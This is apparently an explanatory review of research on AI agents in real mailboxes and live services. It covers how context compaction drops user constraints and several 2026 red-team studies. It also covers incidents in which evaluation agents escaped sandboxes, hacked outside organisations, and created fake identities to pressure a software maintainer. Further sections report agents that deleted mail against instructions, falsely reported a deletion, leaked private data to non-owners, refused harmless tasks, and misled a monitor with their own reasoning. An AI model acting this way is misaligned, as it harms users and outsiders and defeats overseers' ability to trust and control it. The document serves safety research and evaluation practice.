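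Losing a rule also changes behaviour less than you might expect from the retention figures. In 200 medical scenarios that Zerhoudi and colleagues built, Sonnet's summaries kept 81% of the safety rules. The agent still made the right decision in 92.5% of scenarios, compared with 96.5% when it had the full text. Models may avoid some dangerous actions without a rule. Chen found that compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for arbitrary company policies, but by only 6 points for prohibitions that models tend to respect anyway, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. "Wait for my approval before deleting" is closer to a company policy, since deleting old newsletters is normally harmless.

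### Storing instructions outside the summary

To address this, Wang and colleagues store constraints separately. A small language model reads each message from the user and adds any lasting instruction to a list, which the software attaches to the summary after compaction. Across the three types of history, between 90% and 95% of constraints survived, and compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Because the small model reads only what the user writes, it took at most 13 seconds to process a history of 100,000 tokens.

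Telling the summariser to be more careful helped much less than the separate list did. OpenClaw's summarising prompt already has a section for constraints and preferences, but 15 of the 20 summaries in the inbox experiment still lost the instruction to wait. On the ChatGPT conversations, Wang and colleagues took another prompt and added a sentence that asked for every lasting constraint. With gpt-oss-120b, retention rose from 1.3% to 24.8%, compared with 90.3% for the separate list.

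Chen tested a similar method, which copies the rules back into the context word for word after each compaction. It reduced violations to 0% in all seven models and added only about 47 tokens. Chen also found that, without this method, compaction caused no extra violations of rules in the system message, the standing instructions that some programs leave untouched during compaction. When the same rules came from the user in the chat, violations rose by 50 percentage points.

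Any such method depends on recognising the instruction. Wang and colleagues' list was least reliable for constraints on actions, the category that includes waiting for approval, and missed about 12% of them. Zerhoudi and colleagues also separate the safety rules before compressing the rest, and report that every rule survives the first halving. But they count only the rules that their classifier recognised, so the perfect score leaves out the ones it missed.

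In the inbox experiment, the agent deleted mail in 13 of 100 sessions even with the constraint repeated right after compaction. Storing an instruction makes it more likely to be in the model's context, but the model can still fail to follow it. A login token that does not permit deletion would have prevented all 13 failures.

### From the experiments to Yue's agent

Yue's agent may have run on a more capable model than gpt-oss-120b. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) note that Wang and colleagues mostly tested downloadable models with fairly small context windows and cut histories off at 100,000 tokens. Salle's team used stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on programming and research tasks that take hours.

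These models also lost instructions. In one set of tasks, the agent had to rebuild an existing program under three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two were missing after the tenth. This part of the study covered only two programs, and a language model judged which rules were missing.

Salle and colleagues also found that frequent compaction had little effect on the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The agent can recover its progress by rereading its own files, but if compaction drops a rule that appeared only in the conversation, the agent has no other copy. A test that scores only whether the agent finishes the job would miss this loss. In records of real sessions between programmers and agents, compaction dropped instructions on how to work and what not to touch roughly six times as often as it dropped descriptions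 of what to build.

The inbox experiment also simplifies what happens in OpenClaw. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) says that OpenClaw by default prompts the agent to save lasting notes just before compaction. Wang and colleagues do not mention this step, which might have preserved the constraint in some sessions. But they compacted each session only once, whereas a very large inbox could trigger compaction several times. In Chen's tests, violations rose from 0% without compaction to 78% after four rounds.

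The experiment also used a scripted user, whereas a real person might notice a missing condition and repeat it, or answer the agent's questions. The script only told the agent to continue, which may have encouraged it to act. Yue told her agent to stop, so the experiment cannot explain why the agent ignored her.

The experiment may also explain why Yue's agent took on the job of clearing the inbox. In a session that Wang and colleagues describe in detail, the summary dropped the instruction to wait and turned the request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional emails and spam. The agent then deleted ten emails. A summary could have changed Yue's request in the same way, but these experiments can't prove that it did. Even in the inbox experiment, two of the 30 sessions with deletions had summaries that still contained the constraint.

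## Studies that run agents on live services with test accounts

A mailbox that resets after every run helps researchers find what caused a result, but it doesn't fully reproduce a real service such as Gmail. A real service has its own servers, login checks and defences against automated visitors, and a message sent through it arrives in somebody's inbox. In four papers from 2026, researchers ran agents on real services and tried to limit the damage. Three of the studies used accounts that the researchers controlled. The fourth sent agents to ordinary websites and blocked the last step of each task.

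### Twenty researchers and six agents

*Agents of Chaos* describes the loosest of these experiments. A team based mainly at Northeastern University ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and invited twenty AI researchers to make them misbehave. The test was already under way on 10 February, so Yue's case cannot have prompted it.

Each agent had its own virtual machine (a rented cloud computer separate from the researchers' own), its own Proton email account and access to a Discord chat server. Four agents used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The virtual machines kept the agents away from personal files, but each agent could run any command on its machine and rewrite any file in its workspace, including its own instructions.

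Most agents had an owner on the team who set them up and had authority over them. The other researchers were "non-owners" who could write to an agent by chat or email but had no right to command it. Much of the study tested whether the agents respected this difference.

The team wanted to show what can go wrong, which takes only one example, and did not try to measure how often it happens. The paper describes eleven main cases and five more in which the agents mostly resisted. The researchers did not record every failed attempt, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate from the paper.

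### The agent that reset its own email

In one case, a researcher who was not the owner of an agent called Ash asked it to keep secret an invented password she had emailed to it. Ash agreed, but then revealed that a secret existed, though not what it was. The researcher then asked Ash to delete the email.

Ash had no tool for deleting email. As she kept pressing, it looked for other ways and proposed resetting the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" option. She approved, then approved again when Ash asked her to confirm. Ash then wiped its email set-up and reported that the secret was gone.

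Ash had erased only the email configuration on its own machine, so the secret was still in the mailbox, and its owner could see the message on Proton's website. The agent had lost access to its email without deleting the one message it was supposed to delete, and the owner had to set everything up again by hand. The paper's discussion later says that Ash deleted the owner's entire mail server, which overstates the damage because the mail survived.

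Yue's agent acted without asking anyone, while Ash asked the wrong person for confirmation. A rule requiring agents to get approval before destructive actions is therefore incomplete unless the software also checks who is giving the approval.

Using a real mail service also exposed the false report. In a simple simulation, the mailbox is a single list, and a message is either on it or not. Here the agent's local set-up could disappear while the mailbox on Proton's servers stayed intact. A researcher who relied on Ash's report would have recorded a successful deletion.

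### Email released to non-owners

Another non-owner persuaded Ash to hand over a list of other people's emails. He presented the request as an urgent technical problem and described exactly what kind of file he needed. Ash sent him 124 records, each with the sender's address, the subject and an internal message number. Most had nothing to do with him. When he then asked for the text of messages, Ash sent nine emails that were also unrelated to him.

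For a third case, the researchers created a new agent, Jarvis, and a fictional owner, a graphic designer in Texas called Daniel Varga. They gave Varga an address, bank details and a Social Security number, and placed these in ordinary-looking correspondence, such as a request for a refund on a pair of shoes. Jarvis helped fill the mailbox by writing to invented characters. When it declined to send some of the details, including the Social Security number, the researchers sent them manually.

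The agent Jarvis refused when a non-owner asked directly for the Social Security number. But when the non-owner asked for the emails themselves, Jarvis disclosed the number, the bank account and medical details unredacted. It first listed six emails, then returned all 18 conversations from the period after the non-owner asked it to check for omissions.

Jarvis would have passed a test that asked only the direct question. Its refusal seems to have depended on how the request was worded, and it was less cautious with a document that contained the same number. This matters for privacy tests because a person who wants information from a mailbox will often ask for a message or a summary.

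The agents refused some requests. The same researcher told Jarvis that the bank account number was wrong and urged it to edit the stored email directly. Jarvis could have done so, because the mail program kept its files on the same machine, but it refused despite repeated arguments. Another agent refused to send an email with a forged sender address. These refusals are also single episodes, so they do not show that the agents would always refuse.

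### Where real people came into it

The password and Daniel Varga were invented, but other parts of the study involved real people. At the start, the researchers gave the agents the names of lab members and told them to send each one a greeting, leaving the agents to find the addresses. Ash's mailbox therefore probably contained real correspondence with lab members, and some of the 124 records Ash released may have come from that correspondence. Jarvis's mailbox also held a message containing a personal secret about one of the researchers, identified by her real first name.

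Ash then published an account of its first week on the team's Discord server and on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, naming six researchers without asking them. The paper calls this disclosure a genuine privacy violation. One of the six complained to Ash, and the complaint became another test, of how much an agent will give up when someone makes it feel responsible for a wrong. Another agent, Doug, openly gave out its owner's private email address while refusing to arrange a meeting with him.

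The most far-reaching episode came after the two weeks ended. A researcher posing as Ash's owner told it that a man was planning violence. The man was presumably invented, since his name echoes that of the villain in the Book of Esther. Ash emailed the accusation to its whole contact list and beyond. Within minutes, study participants were asking what was going on, and some complained about spam.

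Most of the people affected seem to have been members of the lab or people connected to it, and those who tested the agents had volunteered. But volunteering to attack an agent doesn't imply consent to appear in its public posts. The virtual machines could not stop emails and posts from reaching the outside world, a weakness that has allowed other supposedly isolated tests to harm outsiders.

### Accounts where every recipient is part of the test

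In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by controlling both ends of every exchange. (They are a different team from the one behind the inbox experiment.) They connected an OpenClaw agent on a Mac mini to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and a folder of files. The researchers owned every email address the agent could be led to write to. They ran Stripe in its test mode, which imitates payments without moving money.

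The study covered twelve harmful outcomes, such as emailing a scan of the owner's passport to a stranger, refunding all recent customers or permanently deleting all recent email. The researchers tried to produce each outcome first with the agent in its normal state, then after planting false or malicious material in the files the agent keeps between sessions. These files hold its memories, its owner's profile and its add-on skills. The researchers ran the resulting 88 cases five times on each of four models.

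The researchers counted a case as harmful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation and there was evidence beyond the agent's own report, such as an email arriving at the target address or a refund appearing in Stripe's records. If the agent stopped to ask for confirmation, they counted that as safe behaviour.

| Model | Normal state | Malicious add-on | False memories | Altered profile or instructions |
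|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 55.4% | 44.2% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 57.7% | 80.8% | 63.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 88.5% | 89.2% | 85.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 71.5% | 83.3% | 75.4% |

The first column is the most relevant to ordinary users, because nobody had tampered with the agent. Each model had 60 runs, five for each of twelve outcomes, and between 6 and 22 of them were harmful. That is a high number for actions such as refunds and permanent deletion. The rates are not estimates of how often an agent does damage in everyday use, because the researchers wrote the requests to lead towards harm and the 60 runs cover only twelve situations.

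Wang and colleagues also added safety principles to the agent's standing instructions, such as confirming before it acts on external systems. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this halved the rate in the normal state to 13.3%, but after tampering the agent still caused harm in about 60% of runs on average. Written principles were also a weak safeguard in the compaction experiments.

In this study, Gmail was a live service, and a permanently deleted message was gone, but Stripe's test mode is a simulation that Stripe built and maintains. Test mode is close to ideal for researchers because the agent sees the company's own interface and no customer can lose money. As far as the four papers show, email has no equivalent, so researchers have to set up a closed group of recipients themselves.

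### A small live check on a large simulation

Setting up test accounts takes work, which limits how many runs a team can do. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, did most of their testing in simulation, running each of 105 scenarios three times. They then repeated part of it on real accounts with Gmail and Notion, a service for shared documents. They kept the live part small because they had to add messages and pages to the accounts before each run and clear them out afterwards.

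In each live scenario, the agent's inbox contained an email with sensitive facts about an invented person. Someone with no right to those facts then invited the agent to work on a shared Notion page. The invitation made disclosure look like routine editing. The researchers counted a leak if a sensitive fact appeared word for word in anything the agent wrote to the real page.

The study compared two protections. PrivacyChecker uses a language model to assess whether a flow of information is appropriate and gives the agent advice, which the agent can ignore. FlowSeal, the team's own system, sits between the agent and its tools and can block a write regardless of the model's output. No sensitive facts leaked with FlowSeal, while 34.7% leaked with PrivacyChecker, where 48% of runs leaked at least one.

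The first result is good evidence that the problem exists outside the simulation. The finding of zero leaks is less certain, because Shim and colleagues say only that the number of live runs was small. If there were 25, for example, zero leaks would still be compatible with a true leak rate of about 11%.

The live test may also have made FlowSeal look better than it is, because it counted only word-for-word leaks. According to the paper, FlowSeal's main weakness is that it misses sensitive facts the agent has reworded, and the live test could not have detected those leaks. In the simulation, where a language model judged the leaks, FlowSeal let through 2.3% of sensitive facts under the same kind of attack. That figure is probably a better guide to how well it works.

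FlowSeal also often kept agents from sharing information that the person concerned was willing to share. In a simulated test, agents with FlowSeal delivered such information about 33% of the time, compared with 61% to 86% for agents with four other protections. A system that never shares anything would score well on a privacy test that measures only leaks.

The researchers also took precautions to protect the companies whose services they used. They registered accounts only for this study, invented all the identities and health details, and deleted the material after each run. They kept their traffic within normal personal use and did no stress-testing. In *Agents of Chaos*, by contrast, a researcher deliberately sent one agent large attachments until its mail server stopped working.

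### Real websites with the last step blocked

Test accounts work well for email, but they are less useful when an agent has to book a table or apply for a job, because a real business receives the booking or application. In *ClawBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 153 such tasks across 144 live websites. They handled this problem by letting the agent do everything except submit the result.

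First, a person completed each task and identified the final request, the message from the browser to the website that would place the order or send the application. During the agent's attempt, a browser extension monitored outgoing traffic, intercepted the final request before it reached the site, and saved a copy. The researchers could then check whether the agent had filled in the right details without the restaurant or employer receiving the order or application.

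A language model judged whether each attempt passed by comparing it with the human attempt. People also judged the attempts of two of the models, and agreed with the language model in 93% of cases for one and 85% for the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best of the eight models tested, completing 33.3% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%, and there were 68 tasks that none of the eight completed. More recent models may well do better, so the reasons for failure are of more lasting interest than the scores.

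Many agents got stuck on checks meant to block bots. Some reached the final confirmation but did not press the button, and others refused a harmless task for safety reasons. Failed attempts tended to be longer than successful ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a median of 64 browser actions when it succeeded and 120 when it failed, often because it kept retrying a step the website blocked.

Zhang and colleagues claim only that their safeguard blocks one known request per task, not that it makes browsing safe in general. They left out tasks that involved several irreversible steps, uncontrolled changes to account settings, or payments they could not intercept. Everything before the final request still reaches the website, including searches, logins and any details the site saves as the user types.

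In tests on the 153 human attempts, the safeguard blocked the final request every time. By the rule of three, this puts the failure rate below about 2%, but only for people following the expected route. An agent may take another route, which the scoring allows. For instance, it might book through a site's chat window and send a request that nobody had thought to block.

The method would also be hard to apply to a job like Yue's. A purchase is decided at the last step, so the test can stop there without losing much. Clearing an inbox takes hundreds of small changes, and what the agent does next depends on the results of earlier ones. If the software blocked the first deletion, the researchers would never see whether the agent would have stopped after ten messages or a thousand. To find out, they need a mailbox where the agent can actually delete messages that nobody needs.

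### What the papers report about their precautions

The four teams dealt with the risks to other people in different ways.

| Study | Data | Accounts | People outside the team | Ethical matters addressed | Clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Agents of Chaos* | Invented password and mailbox owner, but real researchers' names and messages | Opened for the agents | Agents could email and post publicly | Concentration of power over AI | An owner rebuilt the email set-up after the reset |
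| Wang and colleagues (Gmail and Stripe) | Planted files and messages, payments in test mode | Controlled by the researchers | None received messages | Accounts, payments, recipients and files | Automatic backup and restore |
| Shim and colleagues | Invented people and health details | Registered for the study | None described | Private data and the burden on service providers | Seeded content deleted after each run |
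| Zhang and colleagues | Files and profile details prepared for each task | New browser profile for each run | Websites received everything except the final request | Irreversible effects on real websites | Final request never sent |

The ethics statement in *Agents of Chaos* is about governments and companies using AI to gain power. It does not discuss the study's own participants, their consent or their data, which is odd in a paper that reports a privacy violation against six named colleagues. Neither this statement nor the one in *Your Agent, Their Asset* mentions approval by an ethics board, though whether such studies need approval depends on formal rules.

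In only four sentences, the statement in *Your Agent, Their Asset* covers most of what an outsider would want to know, but it leaves out whether the passport scan and psychiatric notes in the scenarios were invented. They presumably were, and one more sentence would have made this clear.

Data described as "synthetic" can also include real details. The synthetic mail in EmailBench, another 2026 test set, keeps real people's names. Most of the mail in the inbox experiment came from real Enron employees. It has been public for years, so one more test exposes little that was still private, but the employees could hardly have expected researchers to give it to an AI agent.

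### Common practice, but not yet a norm

These four papers suggest that researchers commonly open their own accounts, invent the sensitive details, keep the recipients within the team and restore or delete everything afterwards. None of the papers reports connecting an agent to someone's everyday mailbox, so doing that for a published study would apparently be unusual.

These four papers don't establish that the field has agreed on a rule, because they are not a systematic sample and other teams may work differently. The descriptions also come from the researchers themselves, so readers can't independently check whether a team deleted its test data or whether a real message got into the test. Researchers have an obvious reason to mention their precautions and say little about shortcuts.

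Convenience could explain much of the pattern. Invented data makes an experiment easier to score, because the researcher knows which facts are secret and can search for them in the agent's output. With a real mailbox, someone would first have to read thousands of messages and decide which were sensitive. Researchers might therefore choose invented data even if they saw nothing wrong with using real mail.

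Published studies also don't show how people use agents informally, as Yue did. Such use comes with no ethics statement and usually becomes public only if something goes wrong. The practice in these papers is still a reasonable standard for planned studies.

### What live services add to a test

The clearest benefit of using a live service is that it keeps an independent record of what happened. Proton's website showed that Ash had not deleted the secret, and Stripe's records showed whether a refund had gone through. A careful simulation can keep such a record too, but it only captures the mismatches between an agent's report and what happened that its designers anticipated.

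Live services also expose problems that have little to do with how well a model reasons. In *Agents of Chaos*, setting up an email account took a lot of human help, and scheduled tasks often failed to start. These faults may partly explain why the agents seemed to lack initiative. The study also found a failure on Discord that a test confined to one channel would have missed. An agent recognized that someone in a shared channel was falsely using its owner's name, but it accepted the same person as its owner in a new private channel, where it had no access to the earlier conversation.

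It is unclear how much of the difference in results comes from the service being live. Zhang and colleagues note that agents score far better on older tests with simulated websites. But the tasks in Zhang and colleagues' study also involve longer forms and more steps that change something, which may help explain the gap. To separate the effects of the tasks and the setting, researchers would need to run the same tasks on a live site and on a faithful copy. Shim and colleagues came closest, though they changed how they counted leaks and which protection they compared against.

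### What test accounts leave out

A test account on a real service can give the same false assurance as Yue's toy inbox. The mailboxes in these studies were small and new. Jarvis's had 18 conversations. Ash's list of 124 emails was longer, but at the average email length in the inbox experiment, it would come to only about 42,000 tokens, less than half of what triggered compaction there.

A mailbox that someone has used for years also contains things that nobody would think to invent, such as half-finished arguments, newsletters that turn out to matter, and messages whose importance only the owner understands. If an agent in a test account deletes an email from a made-up relative, that counts as a mistake only if the researchers have written down that the relative matters. Researchers can add such cases to the account, but only those they can imagine.

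Agents may also notice that they are in a test. When a researcher in *Agents of Chaos* claimed to be the real owner of two agents, one of them, Doug, replied, "If this is a test of whether I'll fall for social engineering: I won't." The other, Mira, listed a test by the lab among the possible explanations. Both had good reason to suspect a test, because AI researchers had been sending them strange requests for days. A brand-new account full of bank details could raise the same suspicion, and an agent that thinks it is probably being tested may be more careful than usual.

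The largest gap is that none of the four studies gave an agent a long, ordinary clean-up job in a large mailbox on a real service, with no attacker and an instruction to wait for approval. Three of the studies had people trying to trick or manipulate the agent, and ClawBench measured whether agents could finish a task. Nothing in the four designs rules out a clean-up test. Researchers could fill a Gmail account of their own with thousands of invented messages, let the agent work until compaction occurs, and compare the mailbox with a backup afterwards.

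## Isolated tests that reached outside people and systems

In July and August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that agents in their tests had acted against people or companies unconnected to the tests. All the tests were cyber evaluations, in which an agent tries to break into a simulated computer system so that testers can measure how dangerous a model might be. None involved a mailbox, but they are relevant to testing on personal data because each team believed its precautions would keep the agents' actions within the exercise.

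### The maintainer in AISI's test

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models attacked two practice networks. Across 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project that the public uses. It researched the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, and invented several identities to pressure one of them to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent messages and files to other people to persuade them to run harmful code.

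AISI found no resulting harm and does not report that the agents obtained private records. But without the maintainers' consent, an agent looked into their backgrounds and tried to deceive one of them.

The agents ran on virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems, and they did not break out of this sandbox. However, AISI had deliberately given them internet access so that they could download tools, and it had no fine-grained controls on what else they did online, so the sandbox did not protect the maintainer.

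On 28 July, AISI's general network security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, but the agents had been acting against outsiders since 25 July. Nobody had set up a system to watch the evaluation as it ran.

About 8% of runs included such actions, but that share is weak evidence of how often they would occur in other tests. Some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going beyond its limits. AISI also hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people, and AISI is unsure whether the agents understood that the people were real.

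### Personal records in Anthropic's tests

On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company noticed until Anthropic reviewed its records.

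One of these incidents clearly involved personal data. Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company but found a real one with almost the same name. In July, Anthropic said the model had reached login details and "several hundred rows of production data", meaning data from a system in actual use. In a more specific follow-up in September, Anthropic said the model had downloaded the email addresses of all the users of a chat application, collected chat histories and deleted a user's account. The model had counted 433 users and referred to them as real people in its reasoning.

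In the second incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database. In the third, an unreleased research model got into one outside system and downloaded files. It stopped after recognising the name of a real company. Anthropic does not say whether these two incidents exposed personal data.

The September follow-up added a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 read one person's private information. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 runs, had missed it. Staff found it in August while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other cases as serious.

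The missed incident is a reason to be cautious about any claim that a search found nothing. METR (2026) reports that an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. This counts against the idea that all such tests go wrong, but the result is provisional, and METR had promised a more detailed update.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures, because the models seemed to believe that everything they attacked was simulated. In September it changed this explanation, concluding that the models had explained away strong evidence to the contrary and had been reckless. This suggests that in a test with synthetic mail, an agent that believes every correspondent is invented may be careless with a real address that gets into the mailbox by accident.

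### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had taken more care over isolation than the other two. Its test environment had no direct internet access, and the company had tested the sandbox beforehand. The agents still escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) says the agents also used four accounts on four other services, two of which they only read.

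OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents obtained "limited private data" from Hugging Face, but does not specify whether the data was about individuals. Some agents also copied private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI's own customer data was unaffected.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and staff linked it to the intrusion the next day. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

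OpenAI could have found out much earlier, because one of its teams had seen an agent with forbidden internet access in late May. But the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know the full significance of such activity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The independent organisations METR and Redwood Research reviewed the incident, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. Their review was therefore not designed to check how OpenAI had handled the warnings in May.

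Most of what is known about these incidents comes from the organisations that caused them. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the models' power. That is hard to believe of the Hugging Face case, because the victim reported the attack first. In AISI's case, the agent approached the maintainer on GitHub, and GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its terms of service.

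### How soon the affected people heard

The delay between an agent's first action against outsiders and the first notice to them ranged from days to months.

| Test | Action against outsiders | Testers found out | Notice to those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | GitHub before 4 August, its users on an unstated date |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July, though one organisation was still out of reach on 30 July |
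| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | By September |
| OpenAI | Hugging Face: 10–13 July | 19–20 July | Hugging Face by 21 July, owners of other accounts later |

The testers notified outsiders fairly quickly once they knew about the incidents. Anthropic sent its first notices three days after identifying them, and OpenAI contacted Hugging Face within about a day of making the connection. Most of the delay came earlier, because nobody was watching the tests closely enough to notice that outsiders needed to be told.

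Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's disclosure. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic on 2 September that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. This is a critic's judgement, but it fits the timeline. The first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions either, so they could not have reported them.

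Notifying an organisation is also different from notifying the people in its records. Anthropic says it has notified all affected parties, but does not say whether these include the users whose email addresses and chat histories the model collected. The company that ran the chat application may have told them. AISI went further here by working with GitHub to notify the individual users its agents had contacted.

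Casar had also asked Anthropic about its rules for reporting incidents to affected parties, and complained that the company had not fully answered. The practical changes AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI describe in their posts cover isolation, monitoring and internal escalation. None sets a deadline for notifying outsiders or gives them a way to complain.

### What the testers changed

AISI used to allow internet access in these cyber tests by default but now requires staff to justify it. It is also adding finer network controls, live monitoring that can block actions, and checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

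Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company paused cyber evaluations of unreleased models and resumed them with new practices, which it also asks outside testers to follow. By default, the test environment must have no connection except to the model, and testers must verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test begins. Anthropic includes outside testers because all four incidents happened in environments from the same outside company. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats this as a weakness in the supply chain for evaluations.

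Prompts must now state which systems, actions and parts of the network the exercise covers. Anthropic wants these limits written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims that the internet is unavailable. A false claim can mislead the model about what is real, and an instruction still applies if the isolation fails.

Instructions remain weak protection. In replays of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since then. These replays started close to a harmful action, when the model was already heading toward it, but they show that an instruction can become less effective within a few turns even while it is still in the model's context.

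Testers now also pay more attention to whether a task is possible. OpenAI's evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. One of Anthropic's models looked for other targets after the environment shut down its assigned target.

Agents also need a way to give up. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to end its task eight times after making its target unreachable, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's software. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a working exit and a promise of no penalty, the model gave up every time within four turns of finding that its target was gone. In Yue's case, it was the user who could not stop the agent from her phone.

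OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning in all evaluations with tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the agents more than a day before they broke into Hugging Face, but this claim is based on the company's own test, done with hindsight.

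Anthropic found that showing a monitor the model's reasoning can make the monitor less effective. One of its monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the incident, because the model kept writing that the environment was simulated and the monitor treated this as true. The same monitor flagged about 50% when it wasn't shown the reasoning. The agent's actions were better evidence than its own account, as they were when Ash falsely reported a deletion.

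### What applies to an agent with a mailbox

The rates from these incidents don't apply to an email assistant, because the testers had told the agents to attack something and had switched off filters that normally block hacking. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's normal standing instructions and software could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same evaluation more than a hundredfold.

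But the normal filters would offer little protection in a mailbox test. A filter for cyberattacks isn't designed to stop a polite email that passes on a friend's diagnosis. An email agent can also reach outsiders without breaking into anything. Agents in AI Village, a public demonstration of AI agents, did this when they emailed strangers.

Researchers who describe an email test as isolated should therefore check that it is. Before the agent starts, they can use its tools to send a message to an outside address they control and confirm that nothing arrives. OpenAI's case shows that a tested sandbox can still fail, so someone also needs to watch outgoing traffic during the run and have the authority to stop the run.

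If a test allows real outgoing mail, recipients need to know whom to contact. The maintainer in AISI's test was dealing with invented people and could not have known that a government institute was behind them, or asked it to stop. A mail server the researchers control could add a line to each outgoing message that names the team and gives an email address that a person checks. If the server adds the line after the agent sends the message and leaves it out of the agent's copy, the notice need not reveal the test to the agent.

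## What research ethics, law and developers' guidance require

The rules for an agent in a real mailbox depend on who runs it, who funds the work and where the people involved live. Some are binding law. Others are conditions people accept when they take a job, join a university or submit a paper. The rest are optional advice. Most of these rules are older than AI agents, so applying them to one takes some interpretation.

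### When correspondents count as human subjects

In the United States, the main regulation on research with people is the Common Rule, which many federal departments and agencies have adopted. It covers research that they conduct, support or otherwise regulate, so it doesn't bind a private user and rarely binds a company that tests products with its own money.

The current version of the Common Rule has applied since January 2019. It defines "research" and "human subject" separately, so a project has to meet both definitions to be covered (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Department of Health and Human Services' *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020) defines research as a systematic investigation, which can include testing and evaluation, designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. Yue's use of OpenClaw doesn't fit this definition, because she only wanted her mail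 sorted.

A human subject is a living person whom a researcher gathers information about by intervening in their life or interacting with them, or whose identifiable private information the researcher obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates. Private information includes anything a person provided for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect not to be made public. An email to a friend about a divorce seems to qualify. *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), a set of ethical principles for computing research, notes that private information could include electronic communications.

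It makes no difference that the researcher already has the mail. *FAQs from Applicants*, written under an older version of the rule, reports that the federal office in charge counted research use of data the investigator already had as "obtaining" it. The current definition includes the words "uses, studies, analyzes", which leaves even less room for doubt.

A researcher could still argue that the study is about software and not about the correspondents. That is reasonable if she only counts how many messages an agent deletes and nobody looks at their contents. The argument is much weaker if she studies disclosure. To judge whether the agent leaked a correspondent's diagnosis, she first has to find the diagnosis and mark it as sensitive, which means analysing private information about that person.

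Some studies with human subjects are exempt from most of the rule. One exemption covers identifiable information that is publicly available, which presumably includes the Enron emails used in the inbox experiment. Another covers information that researchers record without identifiers, as long as they don't contact the people or try to re-identify them. A study with OpenClaw could easily not qualify for the second exemption, because the program stores session transcripts that include the emails it has opened.

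The agent can also turn people into human subjects by writing to them. The Common Rule defines interaction as communication or contact between investigator and subject, and does not mention software that writes on an investigator's behalf. The definition is best read to include such messages, because the researcher set up the agent and gave it the means to send them. Otherwise, a team could avoid review by having an agent contact people on its behalf.

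### Self-experimentation in a shared mailbox

Testing an agent on one's own inbox can be compared to a doctor trying a drug on herself, and American research institutions don't treat self-experimentation as a private matter. Boston Children's Hospital's *Investigator Self Experimentation Policy Procedure* (2024) requires approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that reviews research with people, whenever self-experimentation meets the definition of human subject research. The hospital explains that federal regulations treat research on oneself like research on anyone else. The University of Houston requires review even if the investigator is the only subject.

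Johns Hopkins Medicine's *111.9 Organization Policy on Investigators as Study Participants* (2025) is stricter. It generally discourages investigators from joining their own studies, and those who want to must give a specific justification and get approval beforehand.

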